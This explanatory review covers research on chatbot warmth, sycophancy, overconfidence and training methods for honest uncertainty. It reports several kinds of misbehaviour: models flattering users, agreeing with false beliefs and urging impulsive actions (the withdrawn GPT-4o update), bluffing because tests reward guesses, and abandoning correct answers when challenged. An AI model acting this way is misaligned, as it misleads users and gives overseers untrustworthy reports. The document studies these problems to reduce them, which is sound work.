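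Cheung and Yang counted a reply as compliant unless it contained one of about 30 phrases typical of refusals, such as "I'm sorry". A model that learned to apologise more could score better without refusing more. They also didn't measure factual errors or agreement with false beliefs, so their results don't show whether the method solves the problem in the Oxford study. Researchers could adapt it to do so by pairing messages from users who insist on a false claim with friendly replies that clearly correct the claim.

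A simpler approach is to tell a model to be warm only when this doesn't affect accuracy. Given an instruction of this kind from Shi and colleagues, Llama-8b scored 80% on TruthfulQA and 59% on MedQA, both higher than with a plain instruction. But its empathy score on counselling questions rose only from 3.5 out of 5 with the plain instruction to 3.8, about a quarter of the gain from the fully warm instruction, which scored 4.7.

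### Whether newer models have the same problem

The five Oxford models date from 2024, and companies now train chatbots in more elaborate ways than fine-tuning on a few thousand rewritten replies. No study cited here has repeated the Oxford comparison on a leading model from 2026. GPT-4o seems to have lost less accuracy than Qwen-32b, which could mean that warmth training reduces accuracy less in stronger models, but two models are too few to establish a trend. The Oxford method is still relevant to small companies that build companion or counselling apps by fine-tuning existing models.

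Developers' reports suggest that warmth and honesty still conflicted in later models, but that training can reduce the conflict. Anthropic had its Claude 4.5 models continue conversations in which an earlier Claude model may have been sycophantic. Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately in 10% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. The company attributes these results to a trade-off between friendliness and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku to push back more, which users could find excessive. Yet in simulated conversations, all three models scored 70% to 85% lower on sycophancy than the earlier Opus 4.1.

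OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer in August 2025 after users complained that it was too formal. BGR's *AI Personality Changes* quotes the company as saying that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. But OpenAI also called the changes subtle, and gave "Good question" as an example. A small change in tone might do no measurable harm even if a large one does.

### The combined effect on users

Warmth can harm users in two ways, because a warm model may make more errors and people may accept more of them. The number of wrong answers people accept is

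questions × error rate × share of wrong answers accepted

so increases in the last two multiply. In this invented example, each rises by half.

| Per 1,000 questions | Neutral chatbot | Warm chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 100 | 150 |
| Share of wrong answers accepted | 40% | 60% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 40 | 90 |

Either change alone would raise the number of accepted errors from 40 to 60, but together they raise it to 90.

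The warm chatbot could also lead people to accept more right answers. If users accept 80% of the neutral chatbot's 900 right answers and 90% of the warm one's 850, the number they accept rises from 720 to 765. Users of the warm chatbot then accept 45 more right answers and 50 more wrong ones. This might hardly matter for recipes, but for drug doses the extra wrong answers could do far more harm than the extra right ones do good.

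Multiplying the averages could also understate the harm. Some of a warm model's extra errors occur when it agrees with a user's false belief, and people are especially likely to accept an answer that confirms what they think. If users accepted 90% of the 50 extra errors and 60% of the other 100, they would accept 105 errors in total.

No study cited here measures both a warm model's error rate and how often people accept its errors. Takayanagi and colleagues' experiment with an extroverted financial advisor comes closest, but it measured trust, not how often people followed the bad advice.

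## Why training rewards confident and agreeable answers

The Oxford researchers made their models warmer on purpose. Preference training can also make a chatbot overconfident or too quick to agree without any developer intending it, because the people who rate its answers tend to favor confidence and agreement, as other listeners do.

### How a small preference grows

A reward model gives each answer a score, and its training adjusts the scores to fit raters' choices between pairs of answers under this rule:

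chance that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose two answers differ only in tone, and raters pick the assured one 55% of the time. Under the rule, the assured answer then scores 0.20 points higher. When developers train the chatbot on these scores, they usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model. If the penalty has weight b, the optimal result multiplies the chatbot's starting odds of sounding assured by e^(0.20/b). With a weight of 0.05, a chatbot that sounded assured half the time before training would do so 98% of the time afterward. Real training rarely gets that far, but a slight preference among raters can still make the chatbot sound assured much more often.

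The same preference can outweigh accuracy. Suppose raters give 10 points to an answer that seems right, nothing to one they know is wrong, and 1 extra point to any answer that sounds certain. They catch half of all errors. A cautious model that is right 75% of the time seems right 87.5% of the time and averages 8.75 points. An assured model that is right only 70% of the time seems right 85% of the time and averages 8.5 points plus the bonus, or 9.5. Training would favour the assured model. In general, certainty wins when

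bonus > points for a right answer × share of errors caught × loss of accuracy

Here a 1-point bonus makes up for a loss of up to 20 percentage points of accuracy. If raters caught every error, the bonus would make up for a loss of at most 10 percentage points.

### Early evidence on hedges and stated confidence

The first studies of this problem date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that companies have since replaced. *Relying on the Unreliable* tested nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, on 284 exam questions. When the prompt contained only the question, about 5% of answers expressed any degree of certainty or doubt. When the researchers varied the instructions, often asking for a level of certainty, 20% of answers expressed certainty and 14% contained a hedge. Of the confident answers, 53% were correct, compared with 32% of the hedged ones.

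The researchers traced this pattern to preference training. Earlier versions of the models used more hedges than phrases of certainty, while versions with preference training did the reverse. An open reward model scored plain answers highest, with an average of 4.03, compared with 0.82 for emphatic answers and −1.86 for hedged ones.

The human choices used to train that reward model showed the same bias, but much more weakly. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the answers raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Raters may not have been reacting to tone, because the hedged answers may also have been worse.

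*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of stated confidence by comparing identical answers. The researchers added a line to each copy with a randomly picked confidence rating of either 0 to 3 or 7 to 10. The reward models consistently gave higher scores to the copy with the higher rating, even when the answer was the worse one of its original pair. Answers rarely end with a confidence rating, so the result may not fully apply to confidence expressed in ordinary wording.

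Leng and colleagues also compared open models before and after preference training. Before training, the models' stated confidence was spread across the scale, and afterwards it clustered near the top. Standard preference training generally made the models more accurate, so some extra confidence was justified. But their stated confidence matched their accuracy less closely after training, and it was a worse guide to which answers were right.

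### Early evidence on agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a similar bias towards agreement. GPT-4 labelled 15,000 pairs of answers for 23 features, such as how truthful or empathetic each answer was, and the researchers estimated how much each feature affected raters' choices. Each feature raised or lowered an answer's chance of being chosen by at most about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters chose, but they also favoured truthful answers.

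In another test, users stated one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeable reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeable reply higher 45% of the time. Human raters also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot.

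This was a severe test because the researchers had picked each agreeable reply as the best of 4,096 attempts. But the raters had not stated the misconception themselves, and a user who believed it might have been easier to persuade.

Training against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured became less common. Some kinds increased during Claude 2's own training, but the model was already sycophantic before that stage began.

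### Whether ratings are the main cause

Two papers from November 2026 suggest that preference ratings explain less of the problem than earlier studies implied. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in three families of open models. Much of the sycophancy was already present after pre-training and fine-tuning on example answers, and preference training often added little or nothing. The four most sycophantic datasets were all collections of example answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three sets of human ratings and found that preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average. The largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

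Raters' habits may still affect a model indirectly. Developers often use existing chatbots to write example answers for training, and those chatbots have usually had preference training. A new model could then pick up the habit of agreeing with users from the examples, before anyone rates its answers. If so, changing only the last stage of training would not prevent the habit from forming.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

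OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a training change in April 2025 made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on 27 April to reduce the harm, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

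The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback probably amplified the shift, because it can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Since several things changed at once, we can't tell from this account how much the buttons contributed.

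OpenAI's usual tests of the model's abilities and behaviour had looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It had also given the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users.

The trial with users was a weak safeguard because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had just added to training. A model trained to win users' approval will score well when the test measures that approval. To catch the problem, the company needed a measure that didn't depend on whether users liked the answer, such as how often the model endorsed a plainly bad plan.

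### Tests that reward guessing

Models could learn to bluff even if no human ever rated their tone. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the tests developers use to compare models encourage this. Most give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a model's expected score, however small its chance of being right. With a 30% chance, a guess earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0.

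A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each error. If p is the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. The table shows the result for a model with a 30% chance of being right.

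| Confidence threshold | Penalty for an error | Expected score if it answers | Score for "I don't know" | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary test) | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | Answer |
| 25% | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0 | Answer |
| 50% | 1 | −0.40 | 0 | Decline |
| 75% | 3 | −1.80 | 0 | Decline |

Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave partial credit. Suppose two models can each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and have a 30% chance of guessing each of the rest. If one answers "I don't know" to the rest, it scores 60% on a test that gives no credit for that answer. If the other guesses, it scores 72% on average and gives 280 wrong answers. Developers who want to top the rankings, like human advisors competing for listeners, therefore have a reason to favor guessing. Training on problems that a program marks right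 or wrong creates the same incentive if a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know."

A test that penalises wrong answers can rank models differently from one that counts only right answers. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall, the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 got the most questions right, 68%, but its net score was 46, so it must have answered about 22% wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, although its published error figures imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong.

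Kalai and colleagues' argument better explains why models answer when they should decline than why they sound sure, because a hedged guess on a multiple-choice test can earn as much as a confident one. The reward models' lower scores for hedged answers explain the confident tone more directly.

### How overconfident models are

*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested five older models on newly generated yes-or-no reasoning questions. Each model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 20 to 60 percentage points, with the smallest gap for OpenAI's o1 and the largest for GPT-3.5. People who answered a sample of the same questions were overconfident by about 4 points. Seeing a model's answer raised people's accuracy, but it raised their confidence more.

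Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models released up to 2025 and found a smaller gap. One of their tests, LifeEval, asks a model to guess a person's age at death and state the chance that the guess is within a given number of years. Official life tables give the true chance, so the researchers could vary the difficulty precisely. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were well calibrated on average, while ordinary chat models were not.

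Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, includes a chart-reading quiz with newer models. The table compares some of these results.

| Study | Who answered, and what | Average confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | People, reasoning questions | 70% | 66% |
| Michael and colleagues | 11 models, all tests | 88% | 79% |
| Michael and colleagues | Chat models, LifeEval | 66.5% | 52.8% |
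| Michael and colleagues | Reasoning models, LifeEval | 53.5% | 54.2% |
| Sánchez | Gemini 3.1 Pro, charts | 97.8% | 84.3% |
| Sánchez | GPT-5.6-sol, charts | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Sánchez | Claude Fable 5, charts | 89.3% | 97.1% |

Gemini and GPT-5.6-sol had almost the same stated confidence, but only Gemini was clearly overconfident. Claude Fable 5 was underconfident. The quiz had just 34 underlying questions, each in three versions, so it is weak evidence about these models in general.

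ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, also found large differences among 15 models. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Someone who guessed at random among four options and always stated 25% would score 0.1875. Five of the models did worse than that. The two best, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer (0.105), and Opus was underconfident on all four types of question. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so it isn't a pure measure of calibration.

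### Sure at first, then quick to give way

A model can be too confident in an answer and still abandon it too easily. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, tested this with a version of the judge-advisor experiment that used a language model as the judge. The model, usually Gemma 3 12B, chose between two possible latitudes for a city, received advice supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy, and then answered again. The researchers calculated the model's confidence from its internal probabilities and could hide its first answer when it answered the second time.

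Showing the model its own first answer made it more confident, by about 21 percentage points when the advice contained no information. It also made the model less likely to change its answer when the advice disagreed, from 85% of the time to 39%.

Yet the model gave opposing advice too much weight. When its first answer was hidden, opposing advice lowered its confidence on average 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule justified, while advice that agreed with it had close to the right effect. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer and an advisor who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The model's confidence should fall to 63%, so it should keep its answer. A fall 2.58 times as large would take it to 37%, and the model would switch. The model even tended to switch when the advisor was described as 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss, unless its own confidence was above about 77%.

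People usually make the opposite mistake and give advice too little weight. Kumaran and colleagues found similar patterns in GPT-4o, but they didn't test whether preference training causes them. The advice came from another model, so a tendency to agree with users can't be the whole explanation.

Users can trigger the same behaviour just by expressing doubt. In Sharma and colleagues' 2023 tests, when a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" to correct answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Asking such a model whether it is sure is a poor way to check its answer, because it may apologise in response to the challenge even when the answer was right.

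### Excessive or merely high

High confidence is appropriate when a model is nearly always right. As models improve, they can state more of their answers plainly, and hedging those answers would make them seem less reliable than they are. Hedges also take time to read. Someone who asks for the boiling point of water wants a number, and Kalai and colleagues note that exact probabilities can sound unnatural in conversation. Raters may therefore have good reason to prefer short, direct answers.

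Answers are overconfident when they are right less often than their confidence implies. The choice of questions can easily distort this comparison. Michael and colleagues found that models, like people, are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, partly because confidence changes less than accuracy as difficulty rises. On the hardest LifeEval questions, the models' stated chance of being right was 34.2%, while the true chance was 9.6%.

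Suppose a chatbot always claims 90% confidence and is right on 70% of hard questions and 97% of easy ones. It would look 20 points overconfident on a hard test and 7 points underconfident on an easy one. If a quarter of its users' questions are hard, it is right about 90% of the time, so its confidence matches its accuracy overall. Researchers would need a representative sample of the questions people ask to show that a chatbot is overconfident overall.

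Researchers would also have to measure how confident an answer seems to users. The studies in the table used confidence figures that models gave on request, but most ordinary answers contain no such figure. A model might give an accurate 60% when asked and otherwise state the same answer as plain fact. Researchers would therefore need to compare how often answers without a figure are right with how likely readers think they are to be right.

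Excess confidence can affect users' decisions even after the AI's wording becomes reliable. *Relying on the Unreliable* also reports an experiment in which groups of 25 people decided over 50 rounds whether to rely on an AI's answer or look it up, and learned after each round whether they had chosen well. In the first 20 rounds, the AI sounded sure of five wrong answers for one group and unsure of five right answers for another. While the wording was unreliable, the second group made good decisions 66% of the time, compared with 76% for the first. Once the wording became reliable, the second group's rate rose to 98%, but the first group's reached only 86%.

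## How models can be trained to state their uncertainty honestly

Developers can use training to reward a model for expressing doubt when it is likely to be wrong and confidence when it is likely to be right. Researchers have tried several ways of doing this, which differ in what they count as honest.

### Three aims that can come apart

One aim is calibration, where a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. Another is faithfulness, where the wording of an answer matches the model's internal confidence, even if that confidence is misplaced. Researchers usually estimate internal confidence from the probabilities the model gives each word, or by asking the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree. The last aim is for readers to judge accurately how likely the answer is to be correct.

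A model can meet one of these aims and miss another. Suppose a model is internally 90% sure of half its answers and 50% sure of the rest, and is right at those rates. If it writes "I'm 70% sure" every time, it is calibrated, because 70% of its answers are right. But it isn't faithful to its internal confidence, so readers can't tell which answers are more reliable. Another model might give the same answer every time it is asked a question, say that it is certain, and be wrong on 30% of questions. Its wording is faithful but badly calibrated. A third model might say "very likely" only when its internal confidence and its accuracy are both 60%. This would mislead anyone who didn't know its habit, because most readers take "very likely" to mean about 85%.

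Models have useful information about their own accuracy, but the difficulty is getting it into their answers. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training, but less so after later training. In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026), the probabilities models gave to the words of their answers separated right answers from wrong ones with a discrimination score of 0.73 to 0.86, even in a model with only a billion parameters.

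### Rewarding an honest percentage

The most direct method is to make the model state a percentage and score it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training strengthens those that earn a high reward. Ordinary training of this kind gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani and colleagues also had the model state its confidence, q, and used the reward

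c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The part they subtract is the Brier score for a single answer. A model that claims 95% earns 0.9975 if it is right and loses 0.9025 if it is wrong.

If the true chance of being right is p, the average reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The stated confidence q affects only the last term, which is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise. If the true chance is 0.6, a model that states 0.6 gets an average reward of 0.36, and one that states 0.95 gets 0.36 − 0.35², or about 0.24. Stating 0.25 gives the same 0.24, so underconfidence lowers the reward as much as an equal amount of overconfidence. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets the best expected score by stating its true belief.

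A model that honestly states its probability p of being right earns p² on average, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Not every proper scoring rule has this effect. If the reward were only the Brier penalty, an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right would average −0.24, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would score 0. With a logarithmic penalty, the deliberate error scores better even if right answers earn a point, because the honest 60% answer still averages about −0.07. Adding the point works with the Brier penalty because that penalty can never exceed one point.

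Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The table compares the results on questions of this kind with averages over six other tests, including mathematics and trivia.

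| Training | Right | Calibration error | Discrimination | Right, other tests | Calibration error, other tests | Discrimination, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pre-training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward that includes the Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

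The added penalty nearly eliminated the calibration error on the trained task, with almost no loss of accuracy. Some of the gain came from having the model write out its reasons for doubt before giving a number, since the error rose to 0.09 without that step. But the reward mattered much more than the instruction to write out doubts. When the researchers gave the same instruction to the model trained only on right answers, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

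### Rewarding the choice to answer or decline

Many users want the model to answer if it is sure enough and otherwise to say that it doesn't know, rather than to give a percentage. Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule that encourages this by deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, where t is the confidence threshold. A right answer earns 1 point and declining earns 0, so answering has a better expected score than declining only when the chance of being right is above t.

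Kalai and colleagues want test instructions to state how confident a model should be before it answers, much as some entrance exams in India announce the penalty for wrong answers. The right threshold depends on the use, since a wrong film recommendation matters less than a wrong drug dose. If the instructions state the threshold, a single model can do best at every threshold, whereas otherwise a model that often declines to answer does best on some tests and one that guesses more does best on others.

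Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer doesn't reliably change its behaviour. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept answering even when the stated penalty far outweighed the reward for being right. However, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that one model, Gemma 27B, declined more often as the confidence threshold in its instructions rose. Without a stated threshold, it usually answered unless its confidence was below about 39%. A model may therefore use its confidence to decide when to decline, but with a much lower threshold than a careful user would choose.

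Early attempts to train one model to follow any confidence threshold failed, and *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) explains why. During training, a model tries each question several times. A common algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model answers wrongly twice and declines to answer twice, and declining scores 0. At a threshold of 50%, each error scores −1, so the average is −0.5 and the errors are 0.5 below it. At 90%, each error scores −9, so the errors are 4.5 below the average. The standard deviations are also 0.5 and 4.5, so after the division the errors count as −1 in both cases. Training therefore discourages errors equally, whichever threshold the user asked for.

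He and colleagues removed the division. The very large penalties at high thresholds could then have made training unstable, so the researchers gradually scaled down the rewards at those thresholds during training. When the requested accuracy was raised from 10% to 90%, the share of questions that a 4-billion-parameter model declined to answer rose from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested.

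When the researchers pooled all the questions from eight tests, a larger model missed its targets by only 0.1 percentage points on average. But on SimpleQA Verified, a test of obscure facts, it missed by 37 points. A model that got every answer wrong would miss by 45 points, the average of the ten targets. The larger model would have scored better on that test by declining every question. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses a similar reward, argues more generally that such a rule gives a model an incentive but doesn't ensure that it knows its chance of being right.

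Damani and colleagues' reward can be derived from the threshold reward. Multiplying the threshold reward by 1 − t gives 1 − t points for a right answer and −t for a wrong one, without changing when it is worth answering. Suppose a model states a confidence of q, and someone applies every threshold from 0 to 1, keeping the answer whenever q is at least as high as the threshold. Added up over all thresholds, a right answer scores q − q²/2 and a wrong one −q²/2. Doubling these scores gives Damani and colleagues' reward, which is 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. An honest percentage is therefore useful to users with any threshold, provided that they, or the software they use, compare it with that threshold.

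### Matching the words to the model's confidence

Most answers contain words rather than percentages. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, measured how faithfully 16 models put their confidence into words. For each claim in an answer, they sampled 20 more answers to the same question and used the share that supported the claim as the model's internal confidence. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, rated how decisive the claim sounded, from 0 to 1. The faithfulness score is

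1 − the average gap between decisiveness and internal confidence

and the researchers averaged it evenly over all levels of confidence. A model that always sounds certain therefore scores about 0.5. Without special instructions, the 16 models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54 on ten sets of questions. Many answers contained no hedges at all, even when the model would have given a different answer on the next attempt.

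Some methods for improving calibration made faithfulness worse. With a plain instruction to express uncertainty, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.57 for faithfulness on one set of questions. Adding one established calibration method lowered the score to 0.13, and adding another instead lowered it to 0.21. Instructions telling a model to reflect on its own confidence and include it in the answer worked better, raising faithfulness by up to 61%. The scores depend on the rating model, whose judgements of decisiveness correlated with people's at 0.67 to 0.68, so small differences between models mean little.

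Training can go further than instructions. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, added hedges to a model's own answers according to how much those answers varied, then fine-tuned the model on the result. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* similarly trains a model to decline to answer. It substitutes "I'm not sure" for the answers with the lowest internal confidence, keeps the rest and fine-tunes the model on both. Neither method needs anyone to mark answers right or wrong, which saves work, but neither can teach a model to doubt a mistake it makes consistently.

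In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) first trained a model to give every sentence a confidence score, rewarding it when the scores matched its internal confidence. Among the answers that did this well, training favoured those where the model had also accurately predicted its own success. A second model then turned the scores into hedges that suited the text. The table shows faithfulness and the share of correct answers on ten sets of questions. Faithfulness is measured with a revised version of the earlier score.

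| Model | Faithfulness | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 0.60 | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after both stages | 0.82 | 41% |
| Qwen3 8B, before | 0.54 | 55% |
| Qwen3 8B, after both stages | 0.83 | 57% |
| GPT-5 | 0.61 | 69% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.66 | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.70 | 78% |

The small models ended up more faithful than much stronger ones, even though the researchers gave GPT-5 and the Gemini models the instructions from *MetaFaith*. But a user who wants correct answers would still do better with Gemini. In one comparison, rewarding Llama for good self-prediction improved its faithfulness but worsened its calibration. Its words matched its internal confidence more closely (faithfulness rose from 0.77 to 0.84), but that confidence became a less accurate predictor of whether its answers were correct (the Brier score worsened from 0.20 to 0.26).

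A model may also overrate its own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in an answer, and worse calibrated, when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as the user's. Sycophancy would predict the opposite. Asking a model to assess its answer as if someone else had written it might therefore give a better calibrated estimate.

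### Training with a listener

A model can state its confidence accurately and still mislead listeners, so in 2024 two groups of researchers made the listener part of the training. Their models are long out of date, but the methods still apply.

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, defined a model as calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts. They had Llama 2 7B write many paragraphs on each topic. Another model summarised each set in one paragraph, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared, and they fine-tuned Llama on these summaries. They then used reinforcement learning with a simulated reader, which read each paragraph Llama wrote and assigned probabilities to possible answers to a related question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader assigned to the correct answer.

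Suppose the evidence gives answer A a 60% probability and answer B 40%. Under a logarithmic reward, a paragraph that leads the reader to those figures earns −0.67 on average, while one that leads the reader to 95% and 5% earns −1.23. This reward is safe here because the model can't choose which answer counts as correct, so it gains nothing from a deliberate error. It could gain from one if the reward scored its confidence in an answer it chose itself.

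For both human and simulated readers, the trained model's text led to much better calibrated forecasts than text from versions trained only for factual accuracy, and it was at least as accurate. Forecasts from its text were about as well calibrated as forecasts from GPT-4's text, although GPT-4 was right far more often.

*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) used a simpler listener, which only accepted or rejected an answer. A speaker model wrote ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions. The researchers removed the answer from each response, so the listener had to judge how sure the rest of the text sounded. They then trained the speaker to prefer right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected. Right answers that it rejected ranked lower, and wrong answers that it accepted ranked lowest.

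In a test with people, the original model gave 42 wrong answers to questions that the participants couldn't answer themselves, and they accepted 32 of them. The trained model gave 41 wrong answers, and they accepted 17. They accepted 31 of 37 right answers from the original model and 30 of 37 from the trained one, so they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones rather than just more suspicious. But only five people took part, and some of the improvement may have come from the trained model declining to answer, which it did on about a quarter of questions in a separate automated test.

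Newer methods often add hedges after the model has answered, as Liu, Caciularu and colleagues did. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) also rewrites finished answers, but treats each hedge as a spread of probabilities instead of a single number. This suits phrases such as "likely", which readers interpret differently. According to the paper, the rewriting can't be more accurate than the confidence estimate behind it.

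### What developers ask for and what models do

OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour, the Model Spec (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026), covers both honesty and uncertainty. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists "Express uncertainty" in a 2025 version as a guideline, the document's lowest level of authority, and the rules against lying, sycophancy and factual errors as one level higher. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its Claude models to be calibrated and open about how confident they are.

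These rules don't determine how willing a model should be to risk an error, and current models differ widely in this. In Artificial Analysis' test of factual recall, Claude Fable 5.1 left about 10% of questions without a full answer and Gemini 4 Carbon about 36%. Claude got more questions right, but it also got more wrong, about 22% compared with Gemini's 5%. The table shows how these results score under different penalties.

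| Confidence threshold | Penalty for an error | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 50% | 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 75% | 3 | 2 | 44 |

Claude is the better choice when a wrong answer loses nothing, and Gemini is better when a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains. The gap in the last row could shrink if the instructions stated the penalty for wrong answers, because Claude might then decline to answer more often.

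### Why a model might hedge everything

People often worry that training a model to be honest will make it hedge every answer. Such a model could be perfectly calibrated, for example if it always claimed 70% confidence and was right 70% of the time, but Band and colleagues point out that its confidence would be useless for spotting errors.

Damani and colleagues' reward only slightly favours a model that distinguishes between its more and less reliable answers. If half of a model's answers have a 90% chance of being right and half have a 50% chance, stating those figures earns an average of 0.53, while stating 70% every time earns 0.49. That difference of 0.04 is small compared with the full point for a correct answer, so a model may learn only rough confidence levels. A study by He and colleagues found that every figure from a model trained with this reward was a multiple of 10%.

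*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this with two extra rewards, one for spreading confidence over the whole scale and one for giving confidence values that few other answers share. A model could earn the second reward by randomly changing 80% to 79% or 81%, but varied values help only if the higher ones go to answers that are more likely to be right. Developers should therefore check discrimination as well as calibration.

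### Rivals, simulated readers and new subjects

An honest model doesn't have to sound hesitant throughout, which matters because it might otherwise lose users to one that sounds surer, as cautious human advisors can lose clients. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' model hedged more on questions it got wrong, and gave more detail and sounded more authoritative on those it got right. Gaertig and Simmons found that people accept advice about uncertain outcomes and mainly dislike advisors who say they have low confidence.

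This reply is incomplete, because a model that knows little will still have to say so often. The preference tests also don't show whether people would choose an honest answer over a confident one, because they compared hedged answers only with other hedged answers. People preferred answers from Liu, Caciularu and colleagues' method to those from an earlier method in 95% to 98% of comparisons, on qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness.

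Another problem is that simulated listeners can be more accurate than people and less likely to answer "I don't know". *KnowledgeGain* (2026), a study of what readers learn from science news, compared simulated readers' answers with people's. People answered 35.2% of questions correctly and 24.1% with "I don't know". A language model acting as the reader got 91.6% right and never answered "I don't know". Telling it to play different kinds of people hardly helped. After the researchers limited its memory and let it decline to answer, among other changes, it got 39.1% right and declined 30.4%.

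A model trained to inform a capable simulated reader might write text that confuses a real one. Band and colleagues' results are reassuring, because human and simulated readers made similar forecasts. But the researchers had told the human readers to ignore what they already knew, which real users don't do. Simulated readers are good enough for training, which takes many thousands of judgements, but checking whether the training worked requires tests with people.

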